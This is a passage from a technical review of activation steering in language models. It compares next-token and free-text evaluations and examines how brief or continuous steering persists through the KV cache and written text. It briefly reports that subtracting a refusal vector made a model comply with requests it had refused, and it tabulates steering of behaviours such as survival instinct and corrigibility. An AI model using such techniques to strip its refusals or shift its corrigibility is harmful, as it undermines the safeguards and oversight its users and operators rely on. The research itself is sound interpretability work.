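Next-token scores can show some failures of steering, but reporting only the average hides them. Suppose steering raises the logit difference by 2 on 60% of questions and lowers it by 0.5 on the other 40%. The average change is +1, which looks like a clear success. Tan and colleagues found this kind of split in several real datasets. Researchers can see the problem by plotting the change for each question, without generating any text.

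Braun (2026) studied the same unreliability in a thesis and found that some behaviours are much harder to steer consistently than others. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences in the training pairs pointed in more similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity. If the differences point in many directions, their mean describes most pairs poorly. Researchers can measure this similarity before running any test of behaviour.

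The effect of steering also depends on which answer the model prefers before steering. Im and Li found that on questions where the unsteered Llama 2 model already preferred the target answer, adding the mean-difference vector lowered the average probability of that answer for all seven behaviours they tested. The drop ranged from 7 to 53 percentage points and was largest for survival instinct. The same method had the best average over all questions because it helped so much where the model had initially preferred the other answer.

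Their explanation is that the vector describes how to move from examples without the behaviour to examples with it. Its construction does not account for activations that already have the behaviour, and adding the vector to one of these may push it beyond anything in the training examples. The linear probe's vector was shorter and raised the probability on these questions for all seven behaviours, by 1 to 12 points.

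Whole-response tests can hide the same split if researchers average the judges' grades over prompts. Long responses may make the split worse, because every new prefix is another input, and a first-token test covers only the first one. A vector that helps at the start of a response might do nothing, or do harm, once the text shows the behaviour.

### The same problem in model editing

Researchers who edit models have met a similar problem. Model editing changes a model's weights and is meant to alter one fact, such as who runs a company, without changing anything else. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that many studies have scored edits by teacher forcing, in which the model is given the correct answer and predicts all of its tokens in a single pass.

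Suppose the new answer is "Maria Lopez Garcia" and each name is one token. The edited model predicts "John" as the first name. The scorer marks this as wrong but supplies "Maria" as context for the next prediction. The model then correctly predicts "Lopez" and "Garcia", so it scores two tokens out of three, or 67%. When the model generates the full answer without these corrections, it writes "John" and may never produce the right name.

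*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) measured the effect of teacher forcing by switching to free-running generation while keeping the rest of the evaluation the same. Every editing method scored lower under both prompt formats tested, and the weaker methods lost the most. Teacher forcing had therefore inflated every method's score and narrowed the gap between weak and strong methods. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free-running generation as a core measure, and notes that methods that change the weights aggressively often do well under teacher forcing but much worse when the model writes its own answer.

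Editing is an imperfect comparison for steering. An edit has one correct answer, so a wrong token usually makes the rest of the answer worse. Steering encourages a tendency, which the model's own words can strengthen, so teacher forcing may understate its effect. Still, the editing results show that the error from teacher forcing can be large enough to affect comparisons between methods, and that it can differ from one method to another.

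### Evidence that next-token tests are useful

Next-token tests could still be useful for ranking steering methods, even if their scores don't match the size of the effect in generated text. Im and Li's results partly support this use. They compared four ways of computing a vector for seven behaviours, first on multiple-choice questions and then on open questions that GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10. The table below gives their results for the two strongest methods. Each entry is the gap between steering towards the behaviour and steering away from it, in percentage points of answer probability for the multiple-choice test and in grade points for the open test.

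| Behaviour | Multiple choice: mean difference | Multiple choice: linear probe | Open text: mean difference | Open text: linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 55.0 | 20.4 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility | 61.4 | 42.3 | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 33.2 | 17.2 | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 64.3 | 30.5 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Self-awareness | 50.4 | 22.7 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
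| Survival instinct | 39.6 | 8.6 | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 35.6 | 20.0 | 0.44 | 2.52 |

The mean difference had the largest gap for all seven behaviours in multiple choice and for four of the seven in open text, where it came second to the linear probe on the other three. The two methods based on principal components never came first in either format. Using the multiple-choice test to discard weak methods would have been reasonable here. Using it to choose the best method would have led to the wrong choice for corrigibility, where the probe's vector moved the grades more than three times as much as the mean difference did.

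The multiple-choice scores were much less useful for predicting which behaviours would respond to steering. With the mean difference, refusal had the largest gap in multiple choice, but steering moved its open-text grade by only 0.40 points. One-boxing had the smallest gap in multiple choice and the largest in open text. Across the seven behaviours, the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.46. With so few behaviours this could easily be chance, but it gives no evidence that behaviours with larger multiple-choice effects also have larger effects in open text.

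Im and Li also used different vectors in the two formats. For the open questions, they computed new vectors from full written answers instead of letters. They tuned each vector's strength in the multiple-choice test but used fixed strengths of +1 and −1 in the open test. Their results show that the method that works better in one format often works better in the other, but they can't show that a vector which passes a multiple-choice test will work in free text.

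Another defence comes from work on predicting which concepts a vector can steer at all. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer. If $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for prompt $i$, $W_U$ is the matrix that converts activations into logits, and $t_i$ is the correct next token, the score is

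$$A_{\mathrm{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v \big(W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v = t_i\right]$$

LayerNorm rescales the activation before the output step, and the bracket equals 1 when the top-scoring token is the right one. The score is the fraction of prompts whose correct answer could already be read off at that layer. The reasoning is that the output step is roughly linear, so adding a steering vector adds roughly the logits the vector would produce by itself, and steering succeeds if those logits favour the target token.

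Billa tested this on 24 sets of prompts with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". In five models, the highest score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering on the target word's probability. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero and can't be steered. Among concepts scoring above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three.

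The score was also better than a linear probe at finding where to steer. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe distinguished the target prompts from the others with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. Walsh and Barkett similarly could read a distinction from the activations but couldn't use it to control the wagers.

The prediction has not been tested systematically on free text. All the correct answers in the main experiments were single tokens, and Billa names multi-token validation as the main task for future work. The paper includes a few written completions. When two small models were steered from "London" towards "Paris", one continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Subtracting a refusal vector from a third model made it comply with requests it had refused. These are favourable cases, because the first few words largely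 determine which city the sentence names or whether the model complies.

Other behaviours, such as sentiment, don't depend on a particular word in this way. The sentiment prompts in the same study had "positive" and "negative" as their answers. Gemma 2 2B had a peak score of only 0.13 on them, and steering raised the target word's probability by at most 2 percentage points. Those figures measure how easily a vector can make the model write the word "positive", but a vector could make a whole review more cheerful without making that word much more likely.

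## How steering at one or a few tokens affects text written after it stops

A steering vector added only at the last token of a prompt directly affects only the first token of the response. Any effect on the rest of the text must come from changed entries in the KV cache, changed words in the response, or both.

### Two routes from a brief push to later text

The cache route works through attention. Adding $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at position $j$ changes the value that an attention head computes there by $\alpha W_V v$, where $W_V$ is the matrix that turns activations into values. (This leaves out a rescaling step that most models apply first.) Suppose a later token gives position $j$ a share $w_j$ of its attention, and the push doesn't alter that share. The head's output at the later token then changes by

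$$\Delta o = w_j\,\alpha\, W_V v$$

A token that places 10% of its attention on the steered position receives a tenth of the altered value through this head, and a token that places none there receives nothing through it. The formula doesn't include distance, so token 500 can receive as much of the altered value as token 5 if both attend equally to the steered position. As the text grows, though, each new token has more positions to divide its attention among.

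The push also changes the key at position $j$, and so the share $w_j$. For refusal, this seems to matter less than the change in the value. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that freezing the query–key part of attention at every layer changed steering performance by only 8.83%. Experimenters can also edit the stored values directly. In a small test in *Knowledge Packs* (2026), this shifted coding style about half as much as written instructions did.

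Steering can affect later text through the words already written, even if it leaves no trace inside the model. If steering makes a response open with "Sorry" instead of "Sure", that word stays in the context, and an unsteered model that reads the same opening will probably refuse too. The effect would carry over even if someone pasted the words into a fresh session.

Steering normally affects later text through both the cache and the words already written. The model attends to the steered position when it computes keys and values for each new word, so the effect can pass from word to word through the cache, and the altered cache also influences which words come next. A response that keeps up a behaviour for 500 tokens is therefore consistent with either route. If a chat service saves a conversation as text and rebuilds the cache when the user returns, the effect survives only if the words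 carry it.

### Separating the words from the cache

An experimenter can separate the routes by crossing two choices: which words the context contains, and whether the model processed them with steering.

| | Cache built with steering | Cache built without steering |
|---|---|---|
| **Words written under steering** | Both routes | Text route only |
| **Words written without steering** | Cache route only | Neither |

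To isolate the text route, the experimenter keeps the steered model's words and runs the model over them again from the beginning without the vector. To isolate the cache route, the experimenter keeps the push but replaces the words with ones that an unsteered model wrote. Let $M(w, c)$ be the measured behaviour with words $w$ and cache $c$, each either steered ($s$) or unsteered ($u$). The total effect splits exactly into two parts:

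$$M(s,s) - M(u,u) = \big[M(s,u) - M(u,u)\big] + \big[M(s,s) - M(s,u)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the steered words, and the second is what the steered cache adds to that effect. The difference $M(u,s) - M(u,u)$ also measures the cache's effect, but with unsteered words, so the result can differ. Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests without steering, 80% with only the steered words, 30% with only the steered cache and 85% with both. The steered cache then raises the refusal rate by 5 points with steered words and by 20 points with unsteered words. The increase is smaller with steered words because a model that has already written "Sorry" usually refuses anyway.

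Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, measured the cache route in both ways. Their vector ran from unpleasant states, such as dread and frustration, to pleasant ones, such as relief and serenity. In each session the model visited two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and wrote a few sentences about its experience at each visit. It visited each zone six times. The researchers steered the model during all six visits to one zone, left it unsteered during visits to the other, and switched steering off before asking which zone it would continue in. They scored the choice as

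$$m = \log p(\text{steered zone}) - \log p(\text{unsteered zone})$$

In the first experiment, the researchers kept the words the model had written under steering and computed $m$ twice, once with the original cache and once with a cache rebuilt without the vector. The words alone shifted the choice, and more positive steering made the steered zone more attractive. The original cache added a further shift in the same direction. In the second experiment, the model wrote all its passages without steering, and the researchers applied the vector only while rebuilding the cache over those fixed words. The cache effect was close to that in the first experiment, so it doesn't depend on the model having written emotional text. Random vectors of the same length had average effects near zero.

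The cache effect was robust in five of the seven models tested, but not in Qwen3 32B or Gemma 3 27B. Across successive versions of OLMo 2 32B, it was nearly absent in the base model and emerged mainly during preference optimisation, a late training stage in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. Later layers evidently don't use every change that steering leaves in the cache.

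These experiments steered six whole turns, far more text than one token, and measured a choice between two labels. The final question named the steered zone, which cued the model to attend to the steered passages. Most continuations have no such cue, which may be why *VERS* found that altered cache entries hardly changed later tokens in reasoning answers. Berg and Kaiser also cite work by Sauers and colleagues, who detected emotion-related traces in a model's activations hundreds of tokens after brief steering. Such traces could last that long without changing what the model writes.

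Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, made the written text disagree with the model's cache. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve a puzzle in which a series of moves changes a hidden state, and to write down the state after every move. Part of each state was a single bit. At one written state, they edited the activations to represent the opposite bit but left the printed token unchanged. A model that relied on the printed token would continue from the original bit.

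The next state followed the edited bit 90% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 66% in another. In a test on the second version, with the earlier states supplied to the model, blocking the single attention link from the edited position to the position that predicts the next bit removed 94% of the effect. The edit also had a lasting effect, as the final answers agreed with the edited bit in 85% of runs in the first version and 72% in the second. But the cache had to carry the change for only one step, because the model then wrote down the altered state and could read it as ordinary text. The model had also learned to use exactly these tokens, and the researchers counted only runs without a mistake before the edit.

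### Prefix Steering

Zhu and Zhu ran the broadest test of brief steering. Their method, Prefix Steering, starts applying an existing vector at the final prompt token and stops after one or a few tokens. They tested a one-token span, which covers only the final prompt token, and a five-token span, which adds the first four tokens of the response. They compared both with continuous steering, prompting and no steering on five tasks, using Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B.

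| Task | What counted as success | Accuracy check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusing a harmful request or answering harmlessly | MMLU-Pro exam questions |
| Sentiment | A clearly positive response to a negative text | MMLU-Pro exam questions |
| Politeness | A courteous response to an impolite text | MMLU-Pro exam questions |
| Boxed answer | A last line with the answer in a typeset box | MATH-500 problems |
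| Plain answer | A last line with the answer in plain text | MATH-500 problems |

For the first three tasks, the vector was the difference between average activations on 100 positive and 100 negative examples. For the last two, Zhu and Zhu subtracted the activations on 50 mathematics problems from those on the same problems with a formatting instruction added. They ran every task with both ordinary vector addition and COAST, a method that rotates the activation to a chosen angle from the vector without changing the activation's length. The LLM judge that labelled the responses received no information about how the model had been steered.

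Steering for only one or five tokens often kept much of the behavioural effect of continuous steering and usually reduced accuracy less. In a closer comparison on OLMo 3 7B, steering five tokens generally changed behaviour more than steering one, but with somewhat lower accuracy. Continuous steering had the strongest effect in some settings. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already tend to box mathematical answers, which would make an instruction to box them easier to follow than one to use plain text.

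The paper also tested weakening the steering gradually instead of stopping it abruptly, using linear and exponential decay on OLMo 3 7B, as well as two methods that adjust the strength at each token according to the model's state. Several methods changed behaviour more than steering over short spans did, but none was consistently better on behaviour and accuracy together.

The formatting tasks are the best evidence that brief steering can affect text written much later. The model could write up to 4,096 tokens, and the judge checked only whether the last line had the required form. The first few words of a response nearly settle whether it is a refusal, but the final line of a solution comes after many reasoning steps that have little to do with its format.

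Even so, the formatting results don't show whether the effect persisted through the text already written or through the cache. Steering towards plain-text answers might make the model avoid mathematical markup from its first line, and the plain style of the working would then make a plain final answer more likely, even without any direct effect from the cache. Alternatively, the format of the last line might depend directly on the cache entries for the altered prompt token. Zhu and Zhu could distinguish these explanations by rebuilding the cache without the vector just before the final line and letting the model finish.

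The experiments allowed each span its own steering strength, chosen from 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical length of the activations. On a tuning set, the researchers picked the setting with the most successful responses among those that kept at least 80% of the unsteered accuracy. The results therefore show that a suitably strong push at one token can produce much of the effect of repeated pushes, but not that the later pushes in ordinary continuous steering have no effect. The strengths tested were also a factor of ten apart. If continuous steering works best at 0.3, this search would miss it and make the method look worse than it is, and the same could happen to a one-token push.

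### How one push can imitate a prompt

Prefix Steering began with a mathematical comparison between steering a token and adding one to the prompt. An ordinary instruction also appears only at the start, and it affects later tokens through attention. Zhu and Zhu asked when changing an existing token could have exactly the same effect on an attention head as adding a new one.

Write $a_j$ for the attention weight of token $j$ before normalisation and $v_j$ for its value. Let $t$ be the last token of the prompt and $p$ the token that we might add. Collect all the other tokens into $A = \sum a_j v_j$ and $B = \sum a_j$. With the extra token, the head's output is

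$$o_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{A + a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{B + a_t + a_p}$$

With steering there is no extra token, but $t$ has a new weight $a'$ and a new value $v'$:

$$o_{\text{steer}} = \frac{A + a' v'}{B + a'}$$

The two outputs are equal if

$$a' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

To replace both tokens, the steered token needs their combined weight and the weighted average of their values. If $a_t = 2$ and $a_p = 1$, for example, it needs a weight of 3 and a value made of two-thirds of $v_t$ and one-third of $v_p$. Moving the activation of $t$ a third of the way towards that of $p$ gives the right value. The weight must then be corrected separately, so the theorem requires a direction that changes the weight without changing the value. This condition is fairly easy to meet, because a head compresses the residual stream into a much shorter value vector, which many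 directions in the stream don't affect.

The proof covers a single head in a single layer, read by one token, with all the other activations held fixed. A real model breaks each of these assumptions:

- Every head in the layer reads the same altered activation, and a change that is right for one head may be wrong for another.
- The push changes what higher layers compute.
- The prompted and steered models soon write different words, so their contexts no longer match.

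Zhu and Zhu relaxed the assumption that the reading token stays the same. With one added prompt token and one steered token, steering still matches the added token's effect unless the new reading token's query differs from the old one along one or two particular directions. The error is at most proportional to the size of the difference along those directions. Extra prompt tokens or steered tokens add more such directions, so steering more positions can make the imitation of a prompt more fragile. Measurements on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B followed this pattern, with errors that tended to grow as the researchers added tokens of either kind.

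The behavioural tests used ordinary mean-difference vectors rather than the vectors that the theorem constructs. In OLMo 3 7B, the two kinds of vector were positively but only partly aligned. The theorem therefore motivated the method but did not prove that it works.

Shih and colleagues found further reason not to equate steering with prompting. They scrambled the examples in prompts for tasks such as translating into Spanish, then studied vectors that restored the task. In the two settings they examined, the effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for a correct prompt and a scrambled one. Shrinking the vectors to that length removed almost all of the effect. Copying in the activation from the correct prompt at the same token and layer also did almost nothing. Both tests covered only a single answer, so they don't show whether steering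 resembles a prompt over longer text.

### Trading many pushes for one

The same algebra gives the strength at which one push matches many. Suppose continuous steering adds $\lambda r$ at every position in a set $S$, where $r$ is the steering vector. If the attention weights don't change, the head's output at a later token changes by $\lambda W_V r$ times the total share of attention on those positions. A push of strength $\beta$ at a single position $j$ changes it by $\beta W_V r$ times the share on $j$. Setting the two equal gives

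$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

For example, suppose continuous steering has strength 0.1, the steered positions receive 0.6 of a later token's attention in total, and the chosen position receives 0.1. Then $\beta^* = 0.1 \times 0.6 / 0.1 = 0.6$, so the single push must be six times as strong as each repeated push.

The match isn't exact if the vector also changes the attention weights, and the possible error grows with how strongly the later token's query responds to the change in the keys. Zhu and Zhu tested the formula on OLMo 3 7B by comparing 128 steered positions at strength 0.1 with a single steered position at various strengths. The predicted $\beta^*$ gave the smallest average difference in attention output of the strengths they tried.

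However, $\beta^*$ depends on which token is attending to the steered positions. Suppose that a token much later in the response gives those positions 0.8 of its attention in total but gives the chosen position only 0.02. It would need $\beta^* = 0.1 \times 0.8/0.02 = 4$, so no single strength can match continuous steering for both tokens. The formula also counts only the steering that reaches a token through attention to other positions. Under continuous steering, the vector is also added directly to each new token's residual stream, which doesn't happen after steering stops. Zhu and Zhu therefore chose their strengths by behaviour rather than by this formula.

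### A push at the first word

Brief steering could be especially effective when the opening of a response determines what kind of text follows. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, for example, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) told models to answer mathematics problems without explanation, then steered them towards chain-of-thought (writing out the reasoning before the answer).

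Their vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns many thousands of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. The researchers looked for features that differed between direct prompts and prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning, and kept those that changed the model's answers when steered one at a time. They then raised between one and ten of these features, depending on the model, at the first generation step only. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the average number of tokens per response in brackets.

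| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered at one step | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |

Steering at one step changed the whole response in all four models. In an example from Llama 3.1 8B, the most probable first tokens without steering were the beginnings of an answer, such as a dollar sign or "16". With steering, the most probable first token was "Let", a common start to a worked solution. An unsteered model that reads "Let" as the first word of its own answer may well continue with a worked solution, so the words could carry most of the effect. The activity of the steered features also suggests this, because it peaks early in a response and fades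 quickly even when the prompt asks for reasoning, while the reasoning continues. But He and colleagues didn't rebuild the cache without the vector, so their results can't rule out that the cache carries the effect.

Steering had less effect when it was delayed. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B at a single step and varied which step they chose. When they raised one feature, accuracy fell sharply if they steered after the first step, and it soon approached the unsteered level. When they raised ten features, accuracy declined more gradually. This is partly because a direct answer may last only about three tokens, so late steering comes after the model has given its answer or ended its response. The experiment therefore shows the effect of steering too late for a particular decision, and a delay of a few tokens might matter much less in an essay.

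A lasting change in the text can make answers better or worse. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, one-step steering lengthened Qwen3 4B's average answer from 8 to 418 tokens, while its accuracy fell from 32.8% to 27.7%. In a model trained specifically for reasoning, a version of Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek R1, the average length rose from 105 to 3,742 tokens and accuracy from 34.3% to 41.4%.

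Whether the effect persisted also depended on the vector. He et al. repeated the one-step experiment with an ordinary mean-difference vector in three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 68.4% on GSM8K, nearly as high as the selected feature. Accuracy rose only from 8.4% to 16.2% in Gemma 3 4B and hardly changed in Qwen3 4B. Someone who tested only that vector in Qwen3 4B might have concluded that brief steering doesn't last.

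### Steering a rhyme before the line begins

Poetry shows the cache route more clearly, because a rhyme constrains a word that the model writes several words later. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, gave models the first line of a couplet and steered a single token at its end, either the last word or the line break. The vector was the scaled difference between average activations for lines ending in one rhyme (words like "sick") and lines ending in another (words like "pain"). The models then wrote the second line without further steering.

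The tests covered 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. In nearly all of them, the steered model ended the second line with the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model ended it with the correct one. The exceptions were two small base models that rhymed poorly even without steering.

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the earlier words lead to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, leaving no sign that the text was a poem, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. It still chose the steered rhyme about as often as it recovered the original rhyme from unsteered lines, so steering had shaped the earlier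 words to lead to the new rhyme.

But the words alone don't account for the whole effect. In four couplets, the researchers stopped partway through the second line, at a point where steering strongly changed the next word. The text up to that point was the same with and without steering, so any difference had to come through the cache. In one couplet, before steering, the first token of the steered ending had a logit 2.6 lower than the first token of the unsteered ending. After steering, it was 5.48 higher.

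Much of this difference passed through two attention heads, which read the end of the first line from every position in the second. Running the model without steering, but giving these two heads the outputs they would have had with steering, reproduced between 59% and 93% of the change in the four couplets. The heads affected the next word only at certain positions, mostly near the end of the line. An altered cache entry can therefore have a large effect on a few tokens and little effect on most, which an average over all tokens would hide.

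The researchers found a similar result in question answering. When they steered at the question mark towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye", the models switched more often from "an" to "a" before writing the noun. The two rhyming heads contributed little in this task, so the same model can use different parts of the cache for different behaviours. Both tasks cover short distances, a line of verse at most, and the model can predict roughly where the rhyme or the answer will come. They don't show that steering at one token can still affect text several paragraphs later.

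### The same vector at different positions

Steering at one position can affect a later token only if the model attends to that position when generating the token. In the rhyme study, steering the last word worked in all the models, while steering the line break worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that even in those two models, some information passes directly from the unsteered last word to the next line and weakens the effect.

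In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found stronger differences between positions when steering grammar. They built vectors for tense (past, present or future) and aspect (such as whether an action is completed or ongoing) in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their main experiments steered at every generation step and measured efficacy, the share of outputs that had the intended grammar and weren't broken or repetitive. When the models wrote a sentence on any subject, efficacy was 94% for tense and 66% for aspect in Llama, and 96% and 51% in Qwen. When the models had to repeat or transform a given sentence, which often required different grammar from the steering target, efficacy ranged from 18% to 73% across combinations of model, task and target. Each figure is the best from a search over layers and steering strengths.

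They then added the same past-tense vector at different positions. In one example, the Llama model saw sentences repeated word for word and had to repeat "It is snowing."

| Where they added the vector | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Only the last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| The final prompt token | It is snowing. |
| The generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. |
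| The first generated verb token | It is snowing. |
| The final tokens during generation | It was a day… |

This pattern arises partly because the model uses the activation at each position to predict the next token. Steering at "It" therefore affects the choice between "is" and "was", while steering at "is" comes one token too late to change that choice. At the final prompt token, the model predicts only "It", which is the same in both tenses. The model probably then copies the verb from earlier in the prompt, where it is still in the present tense. Steering all the verb tokens in the prompt changes what the model copies. In the last row, steering produced a past-tense verb, but the model no longer repeated the sentence it was supposed to repeat.

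Prefix Steering works at the final prompt token. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. The opening of a response can determine whether it is a refusal, but the word "It" doesn't determine the tense of the sentence, and here the prompt also contains a verb in the wrong tense. Klerings and colleagues describe their position study as qualitative, and it covers only two target tenses and three examples for each of two tasks. It shows that position can decide the outcome, but not how often each position works.

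### Persistence across layers

An effect can also persist or fade within a single token, as the activation passes through the model's layers. Shih and colleagues tested this by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. If the layers in between had already converted the vector into a lasting internal state, subtracting it would not undo the effect. In two models and four word-level tasks, early subtraction removed the task-specific effect, so the later layers evidently still depended on the vector itself. The effect survived only when the subtraction came late in the network, at depths where unrelated vectors also began to change the answer.

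In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at one layer faded within a few layers and didn't change the model's behaviour, while steering across a range of layers reached the output.

Neither result shows how many tokens a steering effect lasts. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector to one token's activations just before layer 11 and subtracts it just before layer 14. Layers 11 to 13 will already have stored altered keys and values for that token. The subtraction doesn't remove them, so attention can still use them when the model processes a token 50 places later.

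## What happens when steering is applied at every token

Continuous steering intervenes 500 times in a 500-token response, and each intervention after the first acts on a model that earlier ones have already affected. The effects could compound until the text becomes incoherent, or the later interventions could do little more than maintain the effect of the first ones.

### How repeated pushes could build up

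If an experimenter adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream after layer 13 of a 32-layer model at every response token, layers 14 to 32 compute their keys and values for the first token from the altered stream and cache them. At the second token, the same layers read those altered entries through attention and also receive the vector directly. They then cache keys and values that reflect both changes, and read these too at the third token.

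However, the altered cache entries all lie above layer 13. Layers 1 to 13 read only unaltered entries, so for any given text, the activation just before the vector is added is the same as in an unsteered model. The added vectors therefore can't accumulate through the cache at the layer where the experimenter adds them. They can accumulate if the experimenter steers at several layers, because changes made at the lower layers reach the higher ones.

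Above layer 13, attention limits the build-up in another way. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, its output changes by $\alpha W_V v$ if every token carries the same altered value, whether there are 50 such tokens or 5,000. The change can still grow from layer to layer, because each layer's attention adds to the stream and the next layer computes its values from the result. Let $\delta_m$ be the size of the change at layer $m$, $s$ the share of attention that goes to steered tokens, and $c$ the proportion by which a layer would enlarge the change if all its attention went to them. A rough model is

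$$\delta_{m+1} = (1 + cs)\,\delta_m$$

If $c$ is 0.05, a value made up for illustration, the change grows over the 19 layers above the vector by a factor of $1.05^{19} \approx 2.5$ when the model attends only to steered tokens, and by about 1.6 when half its attention goes to an unsteered prompt. At the start of the response, the model can attend only to the prompt, so there is no amplification. Amplification then increases as the response receives a larger share of attention, and levels off. Real layers aren't linear, and $c$ could be negative in some of them, in which case attention would partly cancel the change.

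Steering also changes the keys. If we ignore positional encoding, the vector shifts every response token's key by about the same amount, so a given query's scores for those tokens all rise or fall together. This leaves the balance among the response tokens unchanged but moves attention between the response and the prompt. If a head divides its attention equally between the two and the scores for the response rise by 1, the response's share rises from 50% to 73%. Steering could then weaken the influence of the user's question as well as strengthen the behaviour.

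These limits don't apply to changes in the words the model writes. A different word enters at the bottom of the model, so it can change the activation at layer 13 and everything above it. If steering makes the first paragraph more flattering, reading that paragraph might make even an unsteered model more likely to flatter, and steering the next token adds to that effect. This could continue throughout the text.

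### The case for editing the cache once

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, argue that this kind of amplification makes continuous steering unstable, and propose a single edit to the cache instead. They used it mainly to make small models reason step by step. Their vectors come from pairs of prompts with worked examples, where one prompt includes the reasoning and the other gives only the answers. At each layer, they average the differences between the keys at the last prompt token, do the same for the values, and add the results to the cache entries of one token in a new prompt:

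$$K^* = K + c_k S_k, \qquad V^* = V + c_v S_v$$

After that, the model generates normally. A neutral token at the end of the prompt, such as a line break, ensures the model reads the altered entries before it writes its first word.

According to Belitsky and colleagues, a change to the residual stream affects the remaining layers and later tokens. Steering at every token keeps adding changes, so even small ones compound into "oversteering". No layer processes the entries in the key-value cache again, so the researchers conclude that an experimenter can edit these entries at every layer without the edits compounding.

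Editing the stored keys and values once avoids steering again at every step, but the effect still spreads to higher layers and later tokens. The edited entries stay as they are, but the next token picks up a change from them at the first layer and carries it to the second, where it reads another edited entry. It also stores altered keys and values of its own.

Belitsky and colleagues offer the argument as the "core intuition" behind their method, but they don't measure how the change in the activations grows across layers or tokens. They do compare accuracy on four reasoning datasets, using six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. Editing the cache was more accurate than continuous steering with CAA in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, with differences ranging from nearly 6 points worse to about 5 points better.

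These results don't show that the repeated pushes compounded. Accuracy under continuous steering was within 4 points of the unsteered model's in 23 of the 24 combinations, and about 6 points higher in the other. The researchers had first chosen a layer and strength for each model on a sample of the data, which would tend to rule out settings that broke the text. The scoring could also hide a breakdown. When a response to a multiple-choice question contained no usable answer, the researchers forced the model to choose a letter. They report that under continuous steering, models often produced meaningless text and then had to be forced to choose. They discarded results that depended heavily on these forced choices. Their report of meaningless text is the closest they come to direct evidence of instability, but they give no figure for how often it happened.

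They also varied the strength of the value edit from 1 to 10, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions. Accuracy peaked at 55.0% at a strength of 6 and fell below 52% beyond 8. The unsteered model scored 53.7%. For continuous steering, they tried only three strengths. The two searches can't show which method tolerates a wider range, because strength values aren't comparable between different kinds of vector.

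The single edit lengthened the same Llama model's average response from 122 to 291 tokens. In the printed examples, the unsteered model usually opens with "The correct answer is", while the steered model opens with phrases such as "To understand why". The opening words may therefore cause much of the effect, as they may in He and colleagues' one-step reasoning experiments.

Editing the cache once doesn't prevent loops either. Belitsky and colleagues made a vector for answers that state a strategy and then carry it out. Every response began with "Strategy:", and half went on to repeat that word. They suspect that the strength, which they hadn't tuned for this style, was too high. The altered entry can affect every later token, so a single edit that is too strong can have much the same effect as continuous steering. The method's clearest advantage is speed. Handling one request at a time, it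 took about 10 milliseconds per token, almost the same as without steering, while continuous steering took about 15.

### Steering at every paragraph break

*Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against steering at every token. *VERS* cites it for the finding that editing activations at every token can make a model's output incoherent after a few turns of conversation. Kang, Liu and colleagues propose intervening in the attention mechanism instead. The results in *VERS* suggest that repeated steering can avoid the incoherence if it is applied fewer times.

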